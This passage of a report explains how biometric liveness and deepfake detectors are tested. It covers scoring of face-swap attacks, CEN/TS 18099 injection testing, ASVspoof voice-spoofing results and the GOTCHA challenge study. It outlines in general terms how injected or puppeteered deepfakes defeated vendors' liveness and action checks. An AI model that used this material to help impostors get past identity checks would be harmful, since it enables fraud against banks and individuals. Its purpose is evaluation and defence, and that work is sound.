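Tailoring the fakes to each product is a stronger remedy, and ISO/IEC 19989 requires it for penetration tests, but it makes results harder to compare. In 2021 Audette gave this as a reason for not offering Level 3. Testers would have to know a product almost as well as its developer, which would be expensive, and the laboratory couldn't be confident of repeating the process for the next vendor. iBeta launched Level 3 anyway in June 2025, with attacks and lighting tailored to each system. Its tests should be harder to prepare for than those at Level 1, but a buyer has less reason to treat two passes as equal.

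### A live face swap, scored twice

Consider an impostor who wants to use a live face swap to get past a bank's video check. In the older case, each target requires thousands of images and days of training on a powerful computer. In the newer one, a packaged tool works from a single photo. The points below are invented for illustration and don't come from any official table:

| Factor | Older swap, finding | Older swap, repeating | Packaged tool, finding | Packaged tool, repeating |
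|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the bank's check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim's biometric data | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2 |

An attacker doesn't need a victim's data to find the attack, because they can practise on a friend's face. The packaged tool scores zero for knowledge on the assumption that other users have already worked out which checks it beats.

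The older swap scores 28 in total. If we borrow the smart-card bands just to have a scale, a bank whose easiest successful attack scores 28 is rated as resisting attackers of Moderate potential. With the packaged tool, the total falls to 5 and the bank gets no rating, even though its software is the same.

Part of the fall comes from publishing the older method, which lowers the finding score from 14 to 3. With that change alone, each new victim still adds 14 points, and the total of 17 is enough for a Basic rating. The rest of the fall comes from a better generator that no longer needs the images or the training. Only opportunity stays the same throughout, and it is also the factor the bank controls most directly, for instance by locking an account after a few failed calls.

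### Why a rating goes out of date

Points for finding an attack make sense when every attacker has to find it independently. Once a tool is in circulation, its users share that cost. If building the tool takes *D* hours, each attack then takes *r* hours, and all users together carry out *N* attacks, then:

average effort per attack = *D*/*N* + *r*

Suppose *D* is 2,000 hours and *r* is two hours. The first attack takes 2,002 hours, but after 10,000 attacks the average is 2.2 hours, so a rating based on the first attack would be too high by a factor of about 900. With the older kind of swap, where *r* might be 60 hours, sharing the tool could never bring the average below 60. An evaluator who wants to know how quickly a rating will become outdated should look at *r* and at whether anyone is likely to release the tool.

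The Common Criteria manual warns that public information and sophisticated attack tools can substantially raise an attacker's potential. When evaluators assess a product built around a component that has already passed, they can usually skip weaknesses that were public when the component was evaluated. They must look again if new technology has made an attack much easier, but this happens only when somebody pays for another evaluation.

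iBeta's letters go out of date in two ways. They apply only to the exact version tested, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*, so an update leaves the customer with an untested product. A customer who never updates keeps the tested version but faces newer attacks. Level 1 covers "simple, readily available methods", and that phrase takes in more every year. A swap that needs several days of training is beyond Idiap's Level A, which allows one day. With a packaged tool, the same kind of fake falls within it.

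This already seems to be happening. In the 2021 interview, Schuckers said nobody had considered deepfakes when the levels were new, and asked where they would fit. In August 2023 FIDO added deepfake video to both Level A and Level B, so even its easier group of attacks now includes deepfakes. In 2021 iBeta's auditor at NIST had described Level 3 as work for a laboratory with "national technical means". Four years later it was a commercial service, which iBeta designed partly in response to AI-generated faces, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. By 2026 several vendors had passed, including Shufti, which made no errors, as Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors* reported.

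This evidence is suggestive at best. iBeta's Level 3 may be easier than the Level 3 its auditor had in mind. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta confirms Level 2 PAD compliance for HID*, the vendor HID thinks Level 2 attacks have become more common, but HID had just passed Level 2 and was advertising the fact. A direct measurement would require repeating the same attack every year with the tools then available and recording the hours and money it took.

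### Profiling the attacker before a model's release

AI developers face a related problem when they decide whether to publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They can't recall it afterwards, so they have to judge in advance who might misuse it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that they describe attackers in very uneven detail. Magic's policy specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Others mention only a "low-skilled actor" or don't describe the attacker at all.

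Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes:

| Attribute | Tiers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | 5 | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs that others thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | 5 | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | 5 | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
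| Infrastructure | 4 | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | 5 | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | 5 | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Developers would fill in the profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they have results. That way, they couldn't decide after a worrying result that the attacker was unrealistically capable.

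Zhang's attributes and attack potential both include time, skill and equipment. The main difference is that Common Criteria evaluators score an attack, whereas Zhang describes a person or group. Evaluators also add their points into one total, so a patient amateur and a hurried expert can get the same score. Zhang keeps the attributes separate because such attackers need different help from a model. A lone biologist may want help with planning, while a criminal gang with money but little expertise wants the model to supply the knowledge it lacks.

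Describing the attacker also deals with part of the decay problem. When a better face-swap tool comes out, a fraudster with $500 and one free day stays in the lowest tiers for money and time but can do more. An evaluator can measure that change by repeating the test with the new tool and the same attacker profile.

The laboratories' attackers are rather weak on Zhang's scale. iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2 budgets fall in the lowest tier for money, and a mask costing a few thousand dollars reaches only the second. Level 3 allows 56 hours, or about seven working days. The Hong Kong dating-fraud operation in which police arrested 27 people would be in the third of five tiers for organisation. The comparison is rough because iBeta's limits apply to each species, and a gang could pay for many.

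Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it would need additions for impersonation. It has no attribute for access to the victim's face and voice, knowledge of the particular check, or how many calls the attacker can make before someone notices. The tiers can also be hard to apply. Zhang describes a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure, yet assigns the gang to the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. Evaluators at different companies could easily disagree about such cases, which would make their results difficult to compare even though they had used the same six attributes.

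## CEN/TS 18099 and attacks that bypass the camera

The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard, and the iBeta levels and FIDO pass marks based on it, cover only fakes shown to a working camera. A product could therefore pass every presentation test and still be vulnerable to injection, which bypasses the camera. As detectors got better at recognising presented fakes, attackers had more reason to turn to injection. In 2023 Carta and five coauthors described how injected video can challenge even state-of-the-art liveness detectors.

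The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) responded with a technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually called CEN/TS 18099. It is the basis for a planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. The first working draft of that standard, also titled *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), sets out the vocabulary and test plan in full.

### Methods, instruments and attack types

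An injection method is how an attacker gets data into the system. Some methods use software or hardware that the system mistakes for a real camera. Others replace the real camera's picture on its way to the rest of the system. Injection is generally easier on a computer than on a phone, where it may take some expertise in reverse engineering.

An injection instrument is the fake data itself. It can be an unmodified recording of the victim, a modified one, or an entirely artificial face or voice. Modified instruments include deepfakes prepared in advance and deepfakes made live, so a puppeteered impersonation is a live modified instrument. Instruments made by the same method form a species, as with masks.

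An attack type is a combination of a method and an instrument species. The same face swap delivered by two methods counts as two attack types, and one may work where the other fails. Three methods and 15 species give 45 possible attack types, though some may not apply to a given device.

An attack's method and its instrument need different defences. A product can counter the method by looking for a virtual camera or signs of tampering on the device, or by using cryptography to authenticate the capture. It can counter the instrument by issuing a challenge or looking for flaws in the picture or sound. ISO/IEC recommends using both kinds of defence but lets a product rely on one.

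Random challenges work mainly against fakes prepared in advance, which tend to be the best because the attacker has time to remove flaws. ISO/IEC suggests that having more than a hundred possible orders of challenges can prevent such attacks, and five actions can be ordered in 120 ways. However, a live performer can follow any order, so the draft relies on live fakes having many detectable defects. That was a judgement about the generators of 2024 and 2025, and it becomes less reliable as generators improve.

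### From a working attack to a verdict

An evaluation starts with a document called the security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. The evaluators then look for a way to get a fake into the product, using the simplest one they have. Once they have a working method, they try more elaborate fakes.

If an attack gets past the product once, the evaluators have discovered a vulnerability. If they can repeat the attack at least once, they have exploited it. They then rate the attack by adding up points for time, skill, equipment and other factors, much as smart-card evaluators do. The product fails if the attack's rating is at or below the level of the evaluation.

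| Level | Fakes | Injection methods | Person-days | Ratings of attacks the product must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | Up to Basic |
| Substantial | At least 10 species | At least 2 | 25 | Up to Moderate |
| High | At least 15 species | At least 3 | At least 30 | Up to High |

The Basic level is mostly paperwork, since a developer can declare that the product meets a set of minimum requirements. At the other two levels, evaluators must try at least 10 attack types. The laboratory chooses them and must include some methods and fakes that the security target doesn't list, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare. The evaluation days cover writing the security target, making the fakes and writing the report, as well as testing.

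The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions. The BPCER must match the rate claimed in the security target. ISO/IEC recommends a ceiling of 15%, so a product could reject 45 of 300 genuine transactions and still pass.

This verdict differs from an error rate. FIDO's old levels allowed some share of fakes to succeed. Under the draft, a product fails if an attack with a low enough rating succeeds twice, whether the attack works every time or one time in 50. But at the Substantial level, an attack rated High doesn't count against the product even if it works every time. It is only a residual risk, as under the Common Criteria. The draft defines an error rate for genuine users but not for injected fakes.

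It makes sense to judge injection this way because an attacker can repeat a working injection many times with little effort, whereas a mask has to be made and worn for each attempt. Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the British laboratory Ingenium, made a similar point about scale in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. If an attack can run a thousand times a night, it hardly matters whether it succeeds 5% or 50% of the time.

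The drawback of this approach is that the result depends on how well the evaluators search for attacks and how they score the ones they find. At the Substantial level, a product fails if an attack is worth 39 points but not if it is worth 40, so a slightly better tool could reverse the verdict.

One scoring rule looks doubtful for live impersonation. Evaluators can mark an attack "not practical" if close scrutiny would deter an attacker from trying it, and this apparently excludes the attack from the verdict. The ISO/IEC draft's example of such scrutiny includes an operator who asks for a hand movement in front of the face to rule out puppeteering. But an annex to the same draft describes a live face swap designed to get past an operator who makes that request.

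### Forty days without a working injection

In February 2026 the British vendor iProov (2026) announced that its face liveness product had passed both the High level and a harder level that Ingenium defined itself. The company reported that Ingenium spent 40 days on the evaluation without establishing a working injection method, and that the BPCER was 1.3%. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* repeated these figures from the announcement, so both sources rely on the vendor's account of an accredited laboratory's work.

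Ingenium's own letter about a rival product, Ingenium's *FaceTec 3D FaceScan Level 2 IAD (CEN High) evaluation* (2025), gives more of the design:

| | FaceTec, November 2025 | iProov, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the result | The laboratory | The vendor |
| Ingenium's level | 2, equivalent to CEN High | 4, above CEN High |
| Days | 30, including 20 of active testing | 40 |
| Injection methods | Four kinds in scope | Number not stated, none established |
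| Fakes | 15 species delivered, none successful | Not stated |
| BPCER | "Requirement met" | 1.3% |

The two clean results may mean different things. Ingenium's wording suggests that its fakes reached FaceTec's system, which then rejected them. In iProov's evaluation, apparently no fakes got that far. Under the draft rules, evaluators who can't get any injection method to work in the allotted time don't have to make the fakes. The iProov result is good evidence that the stream is hard to get into, but it may be no evidence that the product would recognise an excellent deepfake if someone later found a way in.

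The FaceTec letter also shows how small the tested sample was. Pairing each of four methods with each of 15 species gives 60 possible attack types. Ingenium counted 20 of these, and only two of the 20 had a High rating. The test covered one version of the software on one model of Android phone, and a vendor's web version can be much easier to attack.

How much should 40 days without success reassure anyone? Suppose the product has a flaw that a team like Ingenium's would need *T* person-days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. Then:

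chance of missing the flaw in 40 days = e^(−40/*T*)

| Average time to find the flaw | Chance that 40 days miss it |
|---|---|
| 13 days | 5% |
| 40 days | 37% |
| 100 days | 67% |
| 400 days | 90% |

The evaluation is strong evidence against flaws that a good team would find in a week or two, but weak evidence against flaws that take months to find. Even this probably overstates the evidence, because a team that has run out of ideas gains little from another day. Preparation and paperwork may also have taken up some of the 40 days, as they did for 10 of FaceTec's 30 days.

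Attackers can search for longer than a laboratory can. Allgrove mentioned an online community of 45,000 users that shares information on injection attacks. If 1% of them each spent a day on a product, they would put in 450 person-days. Working at a laboratory's rate, they would have a 99% chance of finding the 100-day flaw that Ingenium would more likely than not have missed. Their real chance would be lower, since most of them are surely less skilled than Ingenium's staff and would duplicate each other's work. But only one of them needs to succeed, and that person can then share the attack with the others.

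If Ingenium ran the minimum of 300 genuine transactions, the 1.3% BPCER would mean four rejections, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.4% to 3.4%. Even the top of that range is far below the 15% ceiling, so iProov did not get its result by rejecting many genuine users.

Other vendors have since announced passes. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported no successful attacks in tests at a different laboratory. *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reported that ShareID passed both presentation and injection tests. In November, Persona (2026) announced that its Android software had passed at the High level. As with iBeta's list of liveness products, little can be inferred from the absence of published failures, because developers decide whether to publish their evaluation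 reports.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

CEN approved the specification in October 2024 and published it that November. It is initially valid for three years, according to the preview in *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a listing by the standards seller iTeh. After two years, which is about now, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European standard.

Buyers may also see the specification with a later date. The Slovenian version is labelled 2025 but is identical to the 2024 text. The Swedish version, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), is a first edition with the same scope. Both are national adoptions, so a later year doesn't mean a stricter test. iBeta also uses the 2025 label.

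iBeta began testing against the specification in June 2026. Its standards expert, David Yambay, described the programme in a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). iBeta's Level 3 corresponds to CEN High, which Ingenium calls Level 2. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reported that the number of qualified laboratories is increasing.

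Regulation drives much of the demand. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that qualified trust service providers, which supply legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services in the EU, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules. These rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and face-matching accuracy. According to Allgrove, FIDO has also added injection-attack requirements to its certification of biometric components.

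The international standard is further off. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) planned publication for July 2027, and iBeta also expects it that year. Allgrove, speaking in 2026, thought it would take almost another two years, which could mean 2028. ISO gave the work to a joint group of specialists in biometrics and information security, two fields that approach testing differently, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

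Standardisation has been slow compared with the attacks. France's cybersecurity agency already required penetration tests for injection in 2021, in its certification scheme for remote identity checks. Work on the European specification began that September and took a little over three years. If the ISO standard appears on time, it will come six years after the French scheme. Carta cites an estimate by iProov that injection attacks rose by 783% in 2024. iProov sells a defence against these attacks, and without a starting count its estimate doesn't show how common they are, but nobody seems to dispute that they grew while the specification was in preparation.

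Yambay dates the industry's change of attitude to the Arup fraud, which is a little odd, since no liveness product failed there.

### Testing whether the impostor gets accepted

CEN/TS 18099 covers the injection attacks that the older standard left out, but it also defines its scope by where the fake enters the system. It excludes presentation attacks, so ISO/IEC highly recommends testing full systems separately against 30107-3. It also excludes the other points of attack on Carta's diagram and the evaluation of cryptographic components such as secure chips, even though defences against injection usually depend on cryptography. A product could pass both tests and still accept an impostor who injects a forged identity document instead of a face.

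A bank doesn't care how an impostor got in. A better test would start from the outcome to prevent, the system accepting an impostor as the target, and let the testers use any route within a given budget. iBeta partly does this by judging whether the system as a whole prevented the injection attack, so it counts in the product's favour if a fraud check unrelated to biometrics stops the attack.

Another proposed standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would instead cover only the component that detects deepfakes and leave out the security of the overall system. Tests of one component are easier to repeat and compare, and they help developers improve that component, but they can't establish whether an impostor would get past the whole system.

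For someone evaluating a generative model, the outcome alone isn't enough either. Let *q* be the share of attempts in which the fake gets into the stream, and *r* the share of those that the verifier then accepts:

share of impostors accepted = *q* × *r*

If *q* is zero, as it seems to have been in the iProov evaluation, a new model could raise *r* from 10% to 80% and an evaluator would find no uplift. If someone then published an injection method that worked in 90% of attempts, the share of impostors accepted would be 72% with the new model and 9% with the old one. The evaluator should therefore record where each attempt failed, and also test the model with an injection route that works.

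Many people whom impersonators call have no such protection. Ordinary meeting software generally accepts virtual cameras, which people use for backgrounds and filters. On a video call to a finance clerk, *q* is close to 1, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the clerk believes the face and voice.

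## The ASVspoof contests for fake speech

On a phone call, a clerk and any software meant to help have only the caller's voice to judge. Since 2015, speech researchers have tested such software in public contests called ASVspoof. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, the matching software that recognises people by voice, and a spoof is a fake voice meant to fool it.

Each team trains a detector on a shared set of recordings labelled genuine or fake. The detector then scores every recording in an unlabelled test set, and the organisers calculate the error rates. The test set includes fakes from generators not used in the training data, so a detector that has only learned the quirks of the training generators should do badly.

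### From studio recordings to ASVspoof 5

The 2015 contest used ten methods of synthesising or converting speech, only five of which appeared in the training data, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). The 2017 contest covered replayed recordings. The third contest, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), introduced fakes from newer neural networks and attracted 63 teams. The 2021 contest added distortions from compressing and transmitting speech.

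Most of these contests used studio recordings of about 100 people, but an attacker is unlikely to have such clean recordings of a victim. ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, instead used speech from audiobooks that about 2,000 volunteers had recorded on their own equipment (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2026).

Experts in speech synthesis contributed 32 kinds of attack. Eight went into the training set, eight into a development set for tuning detectors, and 16 into the final test, with no overlap. The contributors could try out their development and test fakes on stand-in detectors and adjust the fakes to be more convincing. Seven of the 16 test attacks were adversarial, meaning a filter altered a finished fake to mislead the detector, the speaker-matching system or both.

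The organisers also tried to remove accidental clues. In some earlier contests, genuine and fake recordings differed in ways unrelated to synthesis, which a detector could exploit. The visible paper edges in NIST's photo test created the same problem. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers evened out the recordings' volume peaks, the silences at either end and the overall length.

### Equal error rate and detection cost

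Adjusting a detector's threshold to catch more fakes also makes it flag more genuine speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine speech wrongly flagged. In ISO's terms, this is where APCER equals BPCER, with all attack species pooled. A detector with an EER of 5% can be set to miss 5% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine speech, while guessing gives an EER of 50%.

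The EER is convenient for ranking detectors, but finding the right threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake. It also treats both errors as equally important. ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked detectors by a detection cost function:

cost = *β* × false-alarm rate + miss rate

*β* = (price of a false alarm × share of genuine speech) / (price of a miss × share of fakes)

A miss here is a fake that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is genuine speech that it rejects. The contest's papers use the two terms the other way round.

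Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier *ASVspoof 5* paper, assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

*β* = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9

A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a useful one must score below that. If it misses 5% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine speech, its cost is 0.069. Swapping those two rates raises the cost to 0.105.

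### One fake in 10,000 calls

The assumed share of fakes matters a great deal. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, one in 10,000 of which is fake, and its detector has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct. If 5% of calls were fake, as in the contest, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For even half the alarms to be correct when one call in 10,000 is fake, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

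The detector can still be useful. Suppose the bank calls the customer back after each alarm, and the call always establishes whether the voice was fake. The detector is then worth using if a successful fake costs the bank more than about 105 times as much as an unnecessary callback. At $5 per callback, that is a little over $500, which is small for a bank fraud. The same detector would be a bad idea if each alarm locked the customer's account for a week.

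### Scoring the detector and the matcher together

As with masks, a voice detector's own error rate doesn't measure how many of the fakes it misses would also fool the matcher, or how many genuine customers the detector rejects whom the matcher would have accepted.

In 2019 the contest therefore adopted a "tandem" cost function, which measures how well a detector and a matcher work together. The organisers supplied the same matcher for every team's detector. ASVspoof 5 also let teams build the whole system. It tested them with the right person, other people using their own voices, and fakes of the right person:

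cost = 1.58 × right people rejected + 0.16 × other people accepted + 0.84 × fakes accepted

Each term is a rate, and the weights again come from assumptions about how much harm each error does and how often each case occurs. The organisers' matcher scored 0.69 by itself, where lower is better, and adding one of their baseline detectors only reduced this to 0.68. The best team reached 0.28 using the contest's data and 0.08 with outside data.

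### The best detectors in ASVspoof 5

The contest for detectors alone had the same two conditions. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's data. In the open condition, teams could also build on large speech models trained elsewhere, as long as their training data didn't overlap with the test data.

| Detector | EER | Lowest possible cost | Cost at a preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
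| Better of two baselines | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Closed condition, winner | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Open condition, winner | 2.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Open condition, third place | 3.4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The last column shows why the choice of threshold matters. The winner of the open condition scored every recording between 0 and 1, with higher scores for speech that seemed more genuine. The organisers' preset threshold was −0.64, so at that threshold the most accurate detector in the contest accepted every fake. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found in a third *ASVspoof 5* paper, which covers the full results, that a simple rescaling of the scores largely fixed this. The third-placed team had already adjusted its scores, so its detector would have been the better choice for a bank that used the preset threshold.

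Newer generators weren't always harder to detect. In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an older program that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest came from two recent voice-cloning systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a ready-made voice cloner. The better half of the entries had a median cost of 0.33 against YourTTS. Adversarial filters made some fakes much harder to catch, especially in the closed condition.

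Four of the top five teams in the open condition then ran their detectors on other collections. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5. Apart from one result of 6.9%, they ranged from 10% to 27% on samples from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 contests and a set of celebrity deepfakes from the internet. The detectors had learned a good deal about ASVspoof 5 that didn't help on the other collections, even with fakes almost a decade old.

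### Newer speech models and real call software

The newest speech generators have made detection harder. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight publicly available detectors on English and Spanish fakes from ten speech systems, eight of them from 2025. The best detector, trained on ASVspoof 5 data, had an EER of 29%. Four detectors had EERs of 47% or more, which is at best slightly better than guessing.

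No detector had an error rate below 41% on Seed-VC, a voice-conversion system. This is worrying because live impostors can use voice conversion. Sharma and Wang tested the published detectors without retraining them, so their results don't show how well a detector could do after training on speech from these generators.

Compression and noise had erratic effects. MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 27% to 48%, while loud white noise lowered it to 17%. The noise result probably overstates the detector's performance, because Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes and the detector may have been reacting to the noise itself.

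Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, ran a more realistic test by sending genuine and fake speech through seven call and messaging platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. These apps suppress noise, cancel echoes and compress the sound, and the network may lose part of it. Xue and colleagues trained the same type of detector on different data:

| Training data | EER on original recordings | EER after transmission |
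|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Their own original recordings | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Their own transmitted recordings | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Matched pairs of both, with a new training method | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Sending the speech through an app more than doubled the error rate of a detector trained only on original recordings. Training on transmitted speech reversed much of that increase, so the apps don't erase every trace of synthesis. Unfamiliar data increased errors far more than transmission did. Training on each of eight public datasets, including ASVspoof 5, gave overall EERs from 34% to 50%.

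Ordinary phone lines remove more of the sound. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), many detectors rely on high-frequency traces that phone compression discards. Teams in ASVspoof 5 generally did worse on narrow-band, telephone-quality recordings than on conventionally compressed recordings with a wider frequency range. In the VoxENES test, limiting fakes to roughly telephone bandwidth raised the best detector's EER by only about three points, but a real call does more to the sound than reduce its bandwidth. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes a collection that includes tens of thousands of fakes sent through actual phone calls.

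Call software can also cause detectors to flag genuine speech as fake. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a tool for testing detectors on 31 data sets, warns that a sensitive detector may mistake the effects of noise removal for signs of manipulation. Wang and colleagues warn similarly about neural compression, which leaves traces in genuine speech much like those a speech generator leaves. As more calls pass through such software, false alarms could rise even if the fakes stay the same.

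### How well people recognise cloned voices

People often have to judge a call without a detector. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) measured how well people do this. The researchers used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people, using two short recordings of each person. They recruited 604 listeners online, and each took part in one of two experiments.

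In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. The median listener answered "same" for only 11% of pairs with two different people who sounded alike, so listeners weren't giving that answer to everything.

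The other 300 listeners heard examples of real and AI-generated voices, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. On average, they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. That is a miss rate of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. Someone with these error rates who screened 10,000 calls, one of them fake, would wrongly suspect about 3,300 genuine callers and have a 39% chance of missing the fake.

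Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite reported accuracies of 70% to 80%, mostly with less advanced generators. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites one of those studies for a lower figure, about 60%, on fakes from small open models. The clones in the Barrington study are two years old, so people may well do worse against current ones.

The experiments differ from a real scam in ways that could make listeners do better or worse than a victim would. The listeners gave the voice their full attention, whereas a victim may be thinking about a relative in trouble or an urgent payment. But they also judged strangers from clips that averaged about five seconds, while a colleague or parent knows the real voice and can hear more of it. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with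 open-ended questions. The idea is reasonable, but they never tested it in a live conversation.

### Unseen generators and the price of errors

The contests' most useful rule for evaluating a new generative model is to test detectors on speech from generators they weren't trained on. When a model comes out, existing detectors haven't learned from its output, so an evaluator should first test it against detectors in that state. Repeating the test after retraining the detectors on the model's output would show whether its ability to fool them is likely to last. An evaluator who ran only the second test could judge a model harmless even though it fools every detector in use.

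Held-out generators also need to resemble what attackers will use. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found that newer generators tend to lack the flaws that detectors rely on, and that conversational speech is consistently the hardest to protect. Like ISO/IEC, they judge security by the worst case. The ImageCLEF 2026 contest makes finding a detector's worst case part of the competition by having teams also produce fakes to get past one another's detectors, without disclosing in advance which generators they use (*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, 2026).

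Evaluators should also weigh errors according to how people will use the detector. An EER of 3% could be excellent for choosing which recordings an investigator checks first but far too high for cutting off calls automatically. If evaluators reported the miss rate and false-alarm rate at several fixed thresholds, a bank could calculate its expected cost from what each kind of error costs it and its own estimate of how many calls are fake.

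ASVspoof tests detectors on recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, rather than on conversations. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detectors are also designed to work on a whole file. *SENTRY* (2026) argues that a useful defence against scam calls has to reach a verdict within the first few seconds, since the money may be gone by the time anyone can analyse a recording. The contests can't measure how well an impostor answers an unexpected question, or whether the fake voice breaks down when a clerk asks the caller to whisper or sing.

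## The GOTCHA experiment with challenges on video calls

Many commercial liveness services tell the user to blink, open their mouth or turn their head, because a photo or an old recording can't follow instructions. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether such requests also stop deepfakes and found that they mostly didn't. The GOTCHA experiment, which first appeared the same year, was an attempt to find requests that a live face swap can't handle. The fullest account of the experiment dates from 2024, so it is best read as a historical record, but it is still the most detailed explanation of why a challenge might work.

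### Services that asked only for movement

Li and colleagues attacked online services that airlines, insurers and other companies build into their apps. Six of the vendors were large Chinese firms, whose names the researchers disguised. The attacker had one photo of each victim and six methods for swapping or animating faces. A fake counted as a success only if it passed the liveness check, the vendor's deepfake detector (if there was one) and the face match.

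Two of the Chinese vendors had a working check that asked users to perform actions. At one of them, 97% of the fakes made with the best method passed the liveness check, and 80% passed all the checks. The success rate stayed at about 80% whether the service requested one action or four. Randomizing the order didn't help either, because the researchers had clips of volunteers doing each action and could join them in whatever order was requested. None of the six vendors checked whether the picture jumped between actions.

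Two of the same vendors handled older attacks well, letting through fewer than 5% of the replayed pictures and videos the researchers submitted. A German vendor had passed testing with Level A and Level B fakes under ISO/IEC 30107-3, but deepfakes beat its passive check 84% of the time and its action check 82%. The researchers also got past the face checks in all four consumer apps they tried, using the accounts of consenting volunteers.

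Ann-Kathrin Freiberg of the vendor BioID was more optimistic around the same time. She suggested that existing liveness methods usually catch deepfakes as replayed video, according to Biometric Update's *Academic deepfake research paper suggests liveness detection vulnerable*. Her view may be compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who sent their deepfakes straight to the services, as in an injection attack, rather than replaying them on a screen.

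Large head movements degraded the fakes, and many looked unreal to a human viewer. Yet one vendor's deepfake detector passed every video made with the best method. Another vendor's detector passed about 60% of the face-swapped videos made with that method but only 37% of genuine ones. The services were therefore checking whether users performed the requested action, but were poor at checking whether the video was real. Li and colleagues recommended using actions that are hard to synthesise, but found none in their own tests, where every action had a similar success rate.

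### Where a face swap breaks

*DF-Captcha* (2022) had already outlined a version of this idea for suspicious calls. The person receiving the call would ask the caller to press on their nose, say, or turn around. A deepfake model would then either fail to show the action or show it with obvious flaws. Mittal and colleagues tried to work out which requests would cause which failures by looking at the parts of a face swap:

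| Part | What it does | What upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, landmarks and alignment | Finds the face, marks key points on it and turns it to a standard position | Covered eyes, or a face pushed out of shape |
| Swapping | Redraws the face as the target's | Poses, objects or lighting missing from the training pictures |
| Segmentation | Separates the visible face from hands and objects in front of it | Anything that covers the face, especially if the software lacks this part |
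| Blending and colour correction | Fits the new face into the impostor's head and matches the skin tone | A sudden change of light, or an object that it mistakes for skin |

The early parts are the most reliable because developers can train them on huge collections of faces. The swapping part fails most easily because, in the software Mittal and colleagues studied most closely, an impostor has to train it again for each target and may have few pictures to use.

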